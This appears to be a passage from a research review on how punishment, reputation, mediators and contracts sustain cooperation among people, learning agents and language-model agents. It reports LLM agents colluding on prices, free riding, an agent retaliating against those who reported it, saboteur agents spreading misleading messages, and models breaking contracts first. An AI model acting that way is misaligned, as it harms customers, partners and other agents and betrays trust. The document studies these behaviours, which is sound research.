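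In the first and larger set of conditions, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what participants had. But average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully. In a second set, with more groups per condition, the fall was smaller and less certain, from 0.72 to 0.68. One reason may be that these groups already cooperated well without punishment, which left it little to improve. In the second set, the effect on earnings ranged from a 29% gain to a 44% loss.

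Communication mattered most. Punishment worked better when participants could chat, perhaps because they could agree on what deserved a fine and who should impose it. More rounds helped only in groups that could communicate. The ratio between the cost of a punishment and its impact hardly helped predict earnings. This is surprising given the arithmetic and Egas and Riedl's results. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that context may matter more than the size of the fine, but also that their statistical model may have picked up chance patterns in the data.

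That model still predicted the effects of punishment in new conditions better than any of the 553 people who tried, including 53 academics. The academics did no better than members of the public. Anyone who adds a punishment option to a system should therefore test it in that system instead of relying on intuition.

### Punishment can enforce bad rules too

To keep an agent contributing, a fine only has to exceed what the agent would save by disobeying, whether or not the contribution benefits anyone. A fine of 0.6 units enforces a rule to throw away 0.5 units every round just as well as a rule to contribute 0.5 units to something useful, provided that agents also punish anyone who fails to impose the fine.

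In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proved that punishment can sustain any costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. In their model, agents with a "moralistic" strategy follow a rule, punish those who break it, and punish those who do not punish. If the penalties are severe enough, no other strategy can spread once this one is common. Punishment can therefore preserve a useful, pointless or harmful norm, and which one it preserves may depend on the group's history.

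Price fixing is a practical example. Two competing sellers face a social dilemma because each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if prices stay high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that simple Q-learning agents in a simulated market learned to keep prices well above the competitive level, at their customers' expense, without communicating or being instructed to collude. When the experimenters forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next several rounds. This brief price war usually made the original cut unprofitable. Prices were lower when the agents gave little weight to future profits, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

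Those agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, but language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave GPT-4 agents a similar market and told them to maximise long-run profit. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging well above the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how high prices went, and the agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. If fear of a price war is enough to keep prices high, a regulator searching the price record for punishment might not find any.

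## Do AI agents punish, and does punishment change what they do?

The pricing agents in the simulations above punished a rival by cutting their own prices, which they had to set every round anyway. Paying to fine another agent is a separate act, so an agent needs a separate reason to do it. Even if it imposes the fine, that may not change the offender's behaviour.

Punishment can deter an agent, teach it or disable it. A fine deters an agent if the agent expects it and decides that defecting is not worthwhile. It teaches if losing payoff leads the agent to defect less afterwards, even if the agent never understood the threat. Exclusion disables an agent by stopping it from benefiting from the group's contributions, regardless of what it wants or has learned.

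### Why fines can teach a learning agent

For a reinforcement-learning agent, a fine is a lower reward. Suppose a Q-learner plays the running game with partners that always cooperate. It estimates that defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2, so it defects. After each move, it shifts its estimate for that move a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. (A real Q-learner would also count future rewards, which this example omits.) If its partners now fine every defection by 2, defecting earns only 1. The estimate for defecting falls to 2.8, then to 2.62, and after seven fines it is below 2, so the agent switches to cooperating.

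But punishers learn in the same way. An agent that fines its partner loses payoff immediately, while any benefit comes later and only if the partner learns. The punisher may stop punishing before the partner has learned anything.

Dasgupta and Musolesi studied punishment in groups of five learning agents. Pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds at a time, over 2,000 episodes, and agents could punish after every round. Under direct punishment, players could punish their own partners, while under third-party punishment, agents outside the pair could punish the players. In some groups, agents also chose their partners, guided by a public reputation score. The score rose by 1 for cooperating and 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and 3 for punishing a cooperator.

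Punishing took 3 from the target and 10 from the punisher. In one setup, a punisher whose target had defected got 7 back, for a net loss of 3. No group learned to punish or to cooperate, even where a better reputation could have brought punishers more games. In another setup, such a punisher got 12 back, for a net gain of 2, and every group learned to cooperate. In the published version of the study, Dasgupta and Musolesi call direct punishment effective "when offering a net reward to just punishers".

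Paying punishers undermined cooperation in the experiment with people described earlier. It probably helped here because the simulation paid agents only for punishing actual defectors, while agents lost the full 10 for punishing a cooperator. That rule requires something like a central authority that can identify defectors without error.

With direct punishment, agents at first punished cooperators as well as defectors, which discouraged cooperation. At around episode 140 they began to learn that punishment was rewarded only when it targeted defectors, and at about episode 350 cooperation rose quickly. As defectors became rarer, agents had fewer chances to be rewarded for punishing and did it much less, so the remaining defectors faced little pressure to change. Groups with third-party punishment cooperated earlier and ended up cooperating more, but they never stopped punishing some cooperators.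 Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so fast in these groups that agents saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. They also describe an experiment by Köster and colleagues in which pointless extra rules reduced mistaken punishment by making it easier for agents to learn how punishing works.

Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated most and learned to cooperate fastest, but they earned the least because having two chances to punish after every game doubled the losses from mistakes. Groups with direct punishment and a choice of partners earned the most. As in the human experiments, the amount of cooperation is a poor measure of whether punishment left the group better off.

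Reputation helped agents choose partners, but when third parties could use it to decide whom to punish, groups went back to defecting. A likely reason is that a fine must follow a defection to teach an agent to cooperate. If agents with bad records are fined even in rounds when they cooperate, cooperating looks no better to them than defecting.

### Language models that can choose to face punishment

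A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while it plays a game, so a fine can influence it only through the text it reads.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues had run with people, letting language models choose whether to face punishment. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and put some of its 20 tokens into that group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members. Only one group allowed rewards and fines. Its members received another 20 tokens to keep or spend on one another, and each token spent bought either a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. The prompts suggested no goal. Agents could see what others had done, but the names changed every round, so they couldn't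 track individuals from one round to the next.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with fines | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
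| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models (the o1 and o3 models) all contributed less than the four other models. Outright free riding was common mainly among the o1 models. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the group with fines and never free rode, but it gave only about half of its tokens. An o1-mini agent that had chosen the group without fines wrote that it had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation" and contributed nothing.

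People fined each other more often than they gave rewards, while every model did the reverse. Llama's agents contributed as much as people did while issuing about one fine for every 17 rewards, so fines can hardly explain most of their cooperation. The prospect of fines may still have mattered a little, since one Llama agent argued that contributing fully might influence how others rewarded and punished it.

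Even these few fines were expensive. Llama's agents contributed enough to earn about 51 tokens each per round, but they earned 46.8. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so the missing 4 tokens probably went on fines. GPT-4o's agents contributed 5 tokens less and fined hardly anyone, yet they earned more, at 48.1 tokens.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each played only one game. The design also makes it hard to tell what effect the fines had, because agents chose their own group and those already inclined to cooperate may have preferred the one with fines.

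### Fines that the players may not have noticed

Unlike this design, Teo's compares the same game with and without fines. Teo used the game that Herrmann and colleagues had run in 16 cities, which gives each player 20 tokens per round. The players were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, measured in billions of weights.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Last-round contribution without fines | Last-round contribution with fines | Who received more fines |
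|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | little difference |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | high contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | little difference |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | high contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | high contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | low contributors |

In the human data Teo uses for comparison, the chance to punish raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. At every size, the models contributed slightly less with punishment than without it.

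The models did not retaliate either. How much an agent lost to fines in one round hardly predicted how much it fined others in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. Two of these models fined high contributors in the first round, before anyone had done anything to avenge, so revenge, the likely motive when people do this, cannot explain those fines. Teo also renamed the punishment a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", but no name consistently led to higher contributions.

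These agents may not have known enough about the fines to fear them or retaliate. In the prompts from Teo's appendix, agents deciding how much to contribute saw everyone's past contributions and their own earnings, but nothing about possible or past fines. At most, a fined agent could have noticed that it had earned less than expected. The result is therefore weak evidence of how agents react when they are clearly told about their fines.

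The models' choice of whom to fine is more informative, because the prompt for that decision explained the fines in full. Three of the six models punished the agents that had contributed most, but this pattern changed direction from one size to another and varied with the wording. The software also counted any answer it could not read as a decision not to punish, so the true number of fines may be higher.

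### Copying whoever does better

Punishment did support cooperation in a simulation of the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally. Suppose three diners can each order a better dish that adds 1.5 to the bill but is worth only 1 more to the person eating it. Each diner pays 0.5 of the extra price, so whoever orders the dish gains 0.5 and the other two lose 0.5 each. These payoffs are the same as in the three-agent public goods game, where ordering the cheap dish corresponds to contributing.

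*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2026) used this dilemma to test whether Boyd and Richerson's theory of punishment also holds for language-model agents. The agents followed strategies from the theory and could adopt another agent's strategy through pairwise imitation. Explicit punishment reinforced cooperation even when the researchers varied the mix of strategies.

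Punishment can work here through imitation, which Teo's agents lacked. If fines make defection less profitable, an agent that compares itself with a cooperator has reason to copy the cooperator. The population then becomes more cooperative without any change to the models' weights. However, the strategies came from Boyd and Richerson's model, which already includes punishment, so the simulation is weak evidence that language models would start punishing on their own.

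### Voting to remove a member

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a fishery in which no individual agent gives up anything to punish another. Five agents running on the same model share a lake for up to 12 rounds. They write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. Once a majority approves a rule, the software applies it automatically every round, so no agent can leave enforcement to others. A rule can limit catches, take back any catch above an agent's limit, move resources between agents or remove a member.

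By default, the software takes back the entire excess catch, so this penalty does more to stop agents from keeping extra fish than to discourage them from overfishing.

Rehm tested eight models. When the lake could feed everyone, the group reached the last round without anyone starving in 75% of runs if agents could make rules and in 52.5% if they could not. This difference is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, the group succeeded in 2.5% of runs with rule-making and in none without it. Rehm does not separately report the effect of penalties for overfishing.

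The agents were reluctant to exclude anyone. Proposals to remove a member named on the ballot made up 17% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of these removal proposals passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for 85% of its own proposals to remove another agent and 3% of its own proposals to remove itself.

These proposals were mostly a way to reduce the number of agents who needed food. They did not punish overfishing, so the votes are only indirect evidence about how agents would treat an offender. In a more direct test, Rehm gave agents a fixed proposal to remove a member and added different notes to the prompt. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when the note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the proposal offered. It fell by only 10 points when the note said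 that the removed agent would not survive. Agents might therefore be more willing to exclude a proven offender, but Rehm did not test that.

Timing mattered even more. 8% of votes were in favour when a proposal removed a named agent immediately. Support was 55% when the same rule would remove someone only in a later round and the ballot named nobody, even though most voters mentioned the removal in their explanations. A group that wants to use exclusion as a threat should therefore probably adopt the rule before anyone has broken it.

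Reasoning had the opposite effect here to what Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found. When the lake could not feed everyone, letting the models reason at length before they proposed rules and voted raised success from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successful groups had removed members. Calculating consequences may lead a model to free ride when nothing stops it, but also to conclude sooner that the group needs a harsh rule.

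### An offender that punishment did not stop

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studies punishment in a more open-ended setting, a simulated town called CoordX World. Ten agents, each with its own character profile and all running on the language model Grok 4.20 in non-reasoning mode, acted once per simulated hour. They could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal or set fire to buildings. Punching and intimidating earned the offender Influence, a score that raised its pay for work, and stealing earned it money.

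In their second study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared a town without punishment with two towns where victims and witnesses could report offences. If the system could prove a report, it penalised the offender at once. In one of these towns, the chance of proving a report ranged from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation, based on Australian police statistics. In the other, the system kept a signed record of every action, so it could prove every correct report. The table shows totals from five runs of three simulated days each.

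| | No punishment | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offences | 191 | 267 | 260 |
| Offences by the agent Anchor | 152 | 249 | 251 |
| Offences by the other nine agents | 39 | 18 | 9 |
| Reports | 3 | 43 | 11 |
| Proven reports | 0 | 17 | 11 |

Offences were more frequent with punishment than without it, but the increase may be due to chance, because runs with the same rules varied widely. When proof of an offence was certain, one run had 2 offences and another had 123.

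Anchor's profile asked it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. In the town with uncertain proof, offenders committed 28 offences against agents that had reported them, after those reports were proven. In the town with certain proof they committed 33, 25 of them in a single run. Nikiforakis found this kind of retaliation among people. Teo's agents did not retaliate, but unlike these offenders, they could not find out who had acted against them.

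The other nine agents committed fewer offences when punishment was possible, and fewest when proof was certain. This pattern is consistent with deterrence, but the numbers are small, and hardly any offences led to a penalty because agents had to walk to a police station to report them.

In the next study, agents could report offences from anywhere, and they reported about one in three. The system proved 42% of reports in the town with uncertain proof and 92% in the town with certain proof, where the remaining reports matched no offence. Agents committed 154 offences in the town with uncertain proof and 118 in the town with certain proof. The nine agents other than Anchor committed 28 and 11 of these. The study had no town without punishment for comparison. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties, and after half of all penalties, the punished agent offended again within about an hour. Offenders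 again attacked those who reported them, 15 times in one town and 17 times in the other.

The penalty may also have been too small. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that intimidating someone, the most common offence, earned 80 Influence and that the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of offences reported, the expected loss per offence was about 69 if proof was certain and 34 if it was not, so even an offender that weighed gains against losses would have carried on. Intimidation would have led to an expected net loss only if victims and witnesses had reported more than 38% of offences with certain proof, or 78% with uncertain proof.

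Still, payoffs probably do not explain Anchor's behaviour. The other agents could earn the same Influence from an offence but rarely committed one, and removing the effects of Influence from the game did not clearly change the number of offences. Anchor seems to have offended because its profile called for conflict, and the penalties did not change that profile.

The experiment tested only one model and essentially one offender, whose instructions encouraged the behaviour that the penalties were supposed to stop. The prompts also announced how likely proof was, so the results cannot separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin all helped design the record system being tested, so they had an interest in the outcome. They limited the influence of that interest by registering their hypotheses in advance and publishing every run.

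### What can change a model with fixed weights

These results conflict largely because the studies differed in how punishment could affect later behaviour. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents adjusted after every fine, and the diners could copy a more successful strategy. Teo's agents apparently never read about their fines. Anchor could read about its penalties, but its profile instructed it to seek conflict.

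Unlike a Q-learner, a model with fixed weights can only learn from a fine through text, such as a note that withholding a contribution last time led to a fine of 0.6, and it loses the lesson when the note is gone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents saw their own last five rounds, so by round 7 they could no longer see a fine from round 1. Copies of the model that work elsewhere never see the note, so their victims would have to teach each copy separately.

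Even if punishment doesn't change the punished agent's behaviour, it can influence later agents and the agent's owner. In the donor game described earlier, new agents read the survivors' strategies, so they could learn about punishment from the previous generation. An owner who has to pay the fines has a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to another model. Penalties might have ended Anchor's offences if they had led somebody to change its profile. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organisations that run agents.

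Punishment can deter agents that have no memory, because the prompt can repeat the threat before every decision. In *Law in Silico*, a 2025 simulation cited by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, harsher punishment lowered crime even though agents made only single decisions. For deterrence to work, though, the model must weigh consequences, and the fine must be large and likely enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments, two reasoning models rarely helped others unless a good reputation was worth having, so models like these should also respond to a credible fine. None of the studies here tested this prediction directly by varying the size of a fine that a current reasoning model knew about. If the prediction is right, the models most inclined to free ride without punishment may be the easiest to deter.

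An instruction such as Anchor's can override any of these calculations, and then only disabling the agent is sure to work. Exclusion needs no memory, reasoning or cooperation from the offender, but it needs other agents that are willing to exclude, and Rehm's agents rarely were once the ballot named someone. Mistakes also do more harm under exclusion than under fines. In the three-agent public goods game, an honest agent mistakenly fined 0.6 loses that amount once, but if it is shut out, each of the others loses 0.5 in every later round in which it would have contributed.

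## Which tool works best when they are tested side by side?

Most of the experiments so far tested one tool at a time, each with its own games and models, so the tools are hard to rank. Two studies compared several tools under the same conditions. CoopEval (Tewolde and colleagues) used small games, while *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market. Both also tested mediators and contracts, which depend on an outside party and so serve as a baseline for the local tools.

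### The games and the players

Two of CoopEval's four games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-agent public goods game with the payoffs used here. The third is the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. If both pick 5, each earns 5, but a seller that drops to 4 earns 6. The sellers have the same incentive to undercut each other at every price above 2.

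In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. A partner that keeps everything gets 20 and leaves a trusting investor with nothing.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All had instructions to maximise their own points. To test repetition, Tewolde and colleagues had agents play the same partners repeatedly. To test reputation, they gave each agent new partners every round and showed it those partners' recent games. A fuller version also showed the records of the partners' earlier partners, and of those players' own earlier partners. In every version, agents saw three past rounds, and the continuation probability δ was 0.8.

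In theory, reputation is enough to deter defection with these settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection gains 1 and stays visible for three rounds. If the next three partners all defect in response, the offender can expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95.

### How mediators and contracts change the game

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. Everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. An agent then does at least as well by delegating as by defecting on its own. If its partner delegates, it gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting, because the mediator then defects too. If its partner doesn't delegate, both choices earn the same.

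A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose any agent that defects must pay the other 2. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator receives 2 instead of nothing. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better choice.

CoopEval's agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and then voted for every proposal it approved of, and the game used the winner. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

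### Scores in the four games

The scores measure payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what agents earn if they all defect and 1 is what they earn if they all cooperate.

| | Average | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
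| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Contracts did better than mediation almost entirely because of the public goods game. In that game, a contract makes only the free rider pay, like a fine that nobody has to volunteer to impose. CoopEval did not test punishment by peers, so it cannot show how fines imposed by peers would have compared.

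Mediation did worse because two of the models often failed to use it. GPT-4o averaged only 0.24 with a mediator. In some games it concluded that delegating was its best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts can confuse weaker models too. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which an agent does best by cooperating if its partner does. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve this easier problem for GPT-4o and Qwen.

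### Why reputation did poorly

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational agents. However, the proof for reputation requires more of the agents than the other proofs do. Its strongest version uses the standing rule, and agents need the complete history to work out who is in good standing. When agents can see only a few rounds, the proof shows that nobody gains by defecting first if the others would retaliate, but not that retaliating would be in the others' interest.

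Many agents got bad records in the first round. In that round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before anyone had a record, the four models other than Gemini defected 50 to 100% of the time. Agents then defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Each retaliation also went on the retaliator's own record, where the next partner could easily mistake it for exploitation.

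A good record did not help an agent much either. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Only first-round partners had no history, so part of this difference may reflect mistrust that built up during the game. Still, agents that cooperated could not expect the next stranger to treat them as well as it would treat a newcomer, so they had less reason to earn a good record.

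The agents' written reasoning suggests they were confused. Under reputation, agents mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of decisions and did not give reciprocity as a reason. Tewolde suggests that mediators and contracts are easier to act on because they make the new incentives explicit. Agents have to interpret a history, and these agents had no way to agree on a rule for doing so. This would explain why fuller records lowered scores.

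Another test suggests that the agents were not calculating what a reputation was worth. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that saw only their partner's own games averaged 1.54 points when δ was 0.7 and 1.32 when it was 0.9. A higher δ makes the game more likely to continue and a good reputation more valuable, so agents protecting theirs should have done better at 0.9. The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments did respond to δ in the expected direction, so the problem may be how CoopEval presented the records.

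Reputation worked best in the trust game, probably because only the partner is tempted to exploit someone who cooperates, so the investor just has to judge whether the partner will share. Tewolde warns that CoopEval compared one or two versions of each mechanism, and that other versions could produce a different ranking.

### What happens when successful models spread

The averages count all six models equally, but owners would probably stop using models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues estimated the effect of this with replicator dynamics, a calculation in which models that earn more than average become more common. They started with equal shares of the six models and updated the shares 1,000 times, each time based on each model's earnings against the current mix.

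Suppose half of a population always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and half always defects. Cooperators average a payoff of 1 and defectors average 2. At the rate of change used in CoopEval, the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 47.5% in one step, and it keeps falling until hardly any are left.

Similarly, in CoopEval without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With a mechanism, selection instead raised the average to 0.99 under repetition and to almost exactly 1 under mediation and contracts.

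Repetition gained the most from selection. Models that cooperate with each other and retaliate against defectors earn full payoffs among themselves, so they meet better partners as erratic models disappear. In the public goods game, the score under repetition rose from 0.33 to 0.99. After selection, repetition did about as well as the mechanisms that need an outside party. However, the calculation reuses payoffs from games already played, with no changes in behaviour and no new models, so it doesn't test how repetition would do against a newcomer that has learned to exploit the survivors.

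Tewolde and colleagues could not run this step for reputation. The calculation requires each model's payoff against each combination of the others. Under reputation, agents move from partner to partner, and the outcome of each meeting depends on what both agents did in earlier ones. Changing the mix of models would therefore change every payoff, and the researchers would have had to rerun the games at each step. It is unknown whether selection would also have rescued reputation.

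### A market with defectors

Ng and Shen's market has three goods and 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can produce only one of the goods. Producing a unit lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either other good raises it by 3. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore gains 4 overall. Agents barter with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Goods spoil, so agents can't protect themselves from cheats by hoarding.

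In all eight conditions, agents remembered how each partner had treated them and could post public messages. The "communication only" baseline therefore already allowed direct reciprocity and gossip, and the other conditions measure what each mechanism adds to these.

Ng and Shen ran the first 50 rounds without planted defectors. They then added four agents that always defected, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, which brought the defectors to 16 of the 34 agents. The table shows the honest agents' average cumulative utility.

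| Condition | What it adds | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Software carries out trades that both sides delegate | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Choice of links | Agents cut and request trading links, and see public scores | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Regulator | Software warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
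| Contracts | Agents sign binding deals, with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score for every agent | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints | Victims pay 1 to have an adjudicator judge an offender | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly punishment | Agents pay 1 to take 3 from someone else | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, with a single model, so nobody can tell how much of any gap is due to chance. The order in the middle of the table therefore means little, though the gap between the top and the bottom is harder to dismiss as chance.

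Much of that gap appeared before the first planted defector arrived. In the first 50 rounds, agents with costly punishment earned 41% less than agents that could only communicate. Ng and Shen blame second-order free riding, in which agents leave punishment to others. But if hardly any agents had punished, utility should have stayed close to the baseline. It seems more likely that agents punished one another, at a loss to both sides, or traded less because they feared punishment.

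Global reputation also did worse than communication alone. Each trade moved the public score only a tenth of the way towards that trade's outcome, and newcomers started with a perfect 1.0, so a defector that cheated in its first five trades would still have had a score of 0.59. This leniency may have helped the planted defectors, but it cannot explain why agents with the score were behind in the first 50 rounds. Those agents could already remember and gossip, so the score may have added little, and the shortfall may be due to chance. When agents could also cut links, as in RepuNet, they earned more than the baseline. Leung and colleagues' learners also benefited from records that they could use to choose partners.

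Mediation performed best because neither side can defect on a trade that both have delegated. Agents delegated 58% of their trades, and Ng and Shen stress that delegating was free and took a single step. The safety of trades probably mattered more than their number, since there were only 8,330 trades under mediation and 12,563 in the baseline. These figures don't support Ng and Shen's link between high utility and a high volume of trade.

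### Misleading messages based on true records

Ng and Shen then tried to break mediation by replacing the simple defectors with saboteurs whose messages DeepSeek-V3 wrote. They tried six versions of the saboteurs' instructions. General accusations did little harm because honest agents could check them against the public record of trades.

The most damaging version started with a real trade and added a claim about motive that no record could disprove, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. The saboteurs also made attractive offers and then defected on them. Honest agents' utility fell by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades among honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The mediator could guarantee any trade that two honest agents agreed to delegate, but it could not restore their willingness to deal with each other.

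The 13.3% figure is uncertain because each version ran only once and the first version raised utility by 14%. The drop in trades among honest agents is more direct evidence of lost trust, although the experiment did not separate the effect of the messages from that of the offers. The attack also exposes a limit of accurate records, which can show that a trade took place but not why an agent made it.

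### Why contracts did best in one study and poorly in the other

In CoopEval, agents settled on one contract per game through a fixed procedure, and software made every payment. In the market, agents had to propose, review and sign each deal separately. They drew up 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 of them and let another 725 expire. Of the 3,330 that came due, they breached 21%, despite the penalty. Only 2,717 trades took place, less than a quarter of the baseline number. Utility was only 7% below the baseline, so the average trade must have been worth far more, but not enough to make up for the missing trades.

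The two studies also compared contracts with different baselines. In CoopEval, agents without a contract played once, with no memory or messages, and nearly always defected. In the market, memory and gossip already gave agents reasons to trade honestly, so contracts had less to add, and agents still had to put effort into making them.

The form of a contract also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board of coloured squares. Moving onto a square used up a chip of its colour, and many routes required chips that only the other player had. Agents could promise to supply the chips for each other's moves and later break the promise. When software carried out contracts automatically, the two players' combined score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

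A contract in ordinary language could do harm. Under this kind of contract, a separate language model read the agents' negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 46% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with an automatic one. Agents promised about as much under either kind of contract, usually too little to reach the goal. But with the contract in ordinary language, they were more likely to think they had promised enough, and they arranged fewer additional trades. The six models were older or smaller, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and each played only with a copy of itself.

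### What an outside party has to provide

A mediator must be able to act for both agents or hold the goods they exchange. Both agents must be able to reach it before they deal and trust it to follow its announced plan. In CoopEval and the market, the software that ran the game served as the mediator without making mistakes or charging a fee. Agents might accept a fee. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that delegate get 2 each, while an agent that backs out gets 1, so delegating is worthwhile if the fee is below 1.

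Checking quality may be harder than collecting a fee. The market's software had an exact definition of one unit of a good, but a real mediator may not know whether a report is accurate or a repair will last. A contract likewise needs somebody who can recognise a breach and collect the payment. Partner recognition, gossip and peer punishment work without a third party to do this.

Without an enforcer, contracts depend on the same incentives as any other promise. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol supply contracts that nothing enforced. The partner kept its side for as long as the model did, but the models still broke the contract first in 16 to 90% of games, depending on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a buyer, which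 typically withheld the last payment once all the goods had arrived.

Instructing the models not to break a contract first, or telling them that they would deal with the same partner again, lowered the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1%, while making the contracts easier to keep did not help. The models also earned less with these prompts, so an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to leave the instruction out. The prospect of another deal does not depend on the owner's goodwill, as long as the partner can recognise the agent when it returns.

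## What goes wrong when there are many agents?

Partner recognition deters cheating only if the same two agents are likely to meet again, and every additional agent makes that less likely. Suppose N agents play the running game in random pairs. Each agent plays grim trigger against every partner separately and ignores what happens between others. A given pair meets on average once every N − 1 rounds.

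As in the two-agent game, cooperating pays if an agent can expect at least one later meeting with the same partner. It can expect δ/(1 − δ) further rounds in total, and one in N − 1 of them brings that partner. Cooperation therefore requires

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ N − 1, or δ ≥ (N − 1)/N.

For two agents, this threshold is one half. For 100 agents it is 0.99, and for 10,000 it is 0.9999, which means that an agent must expect 9,999 more rounds. The threshold rises slightly if some agents never cooperate. If one in ten never does, an agent meeting a stranger has only a 90% chance of having a relationship to lose, and each of 100 agents must expect 110 more rounds instead of 99.

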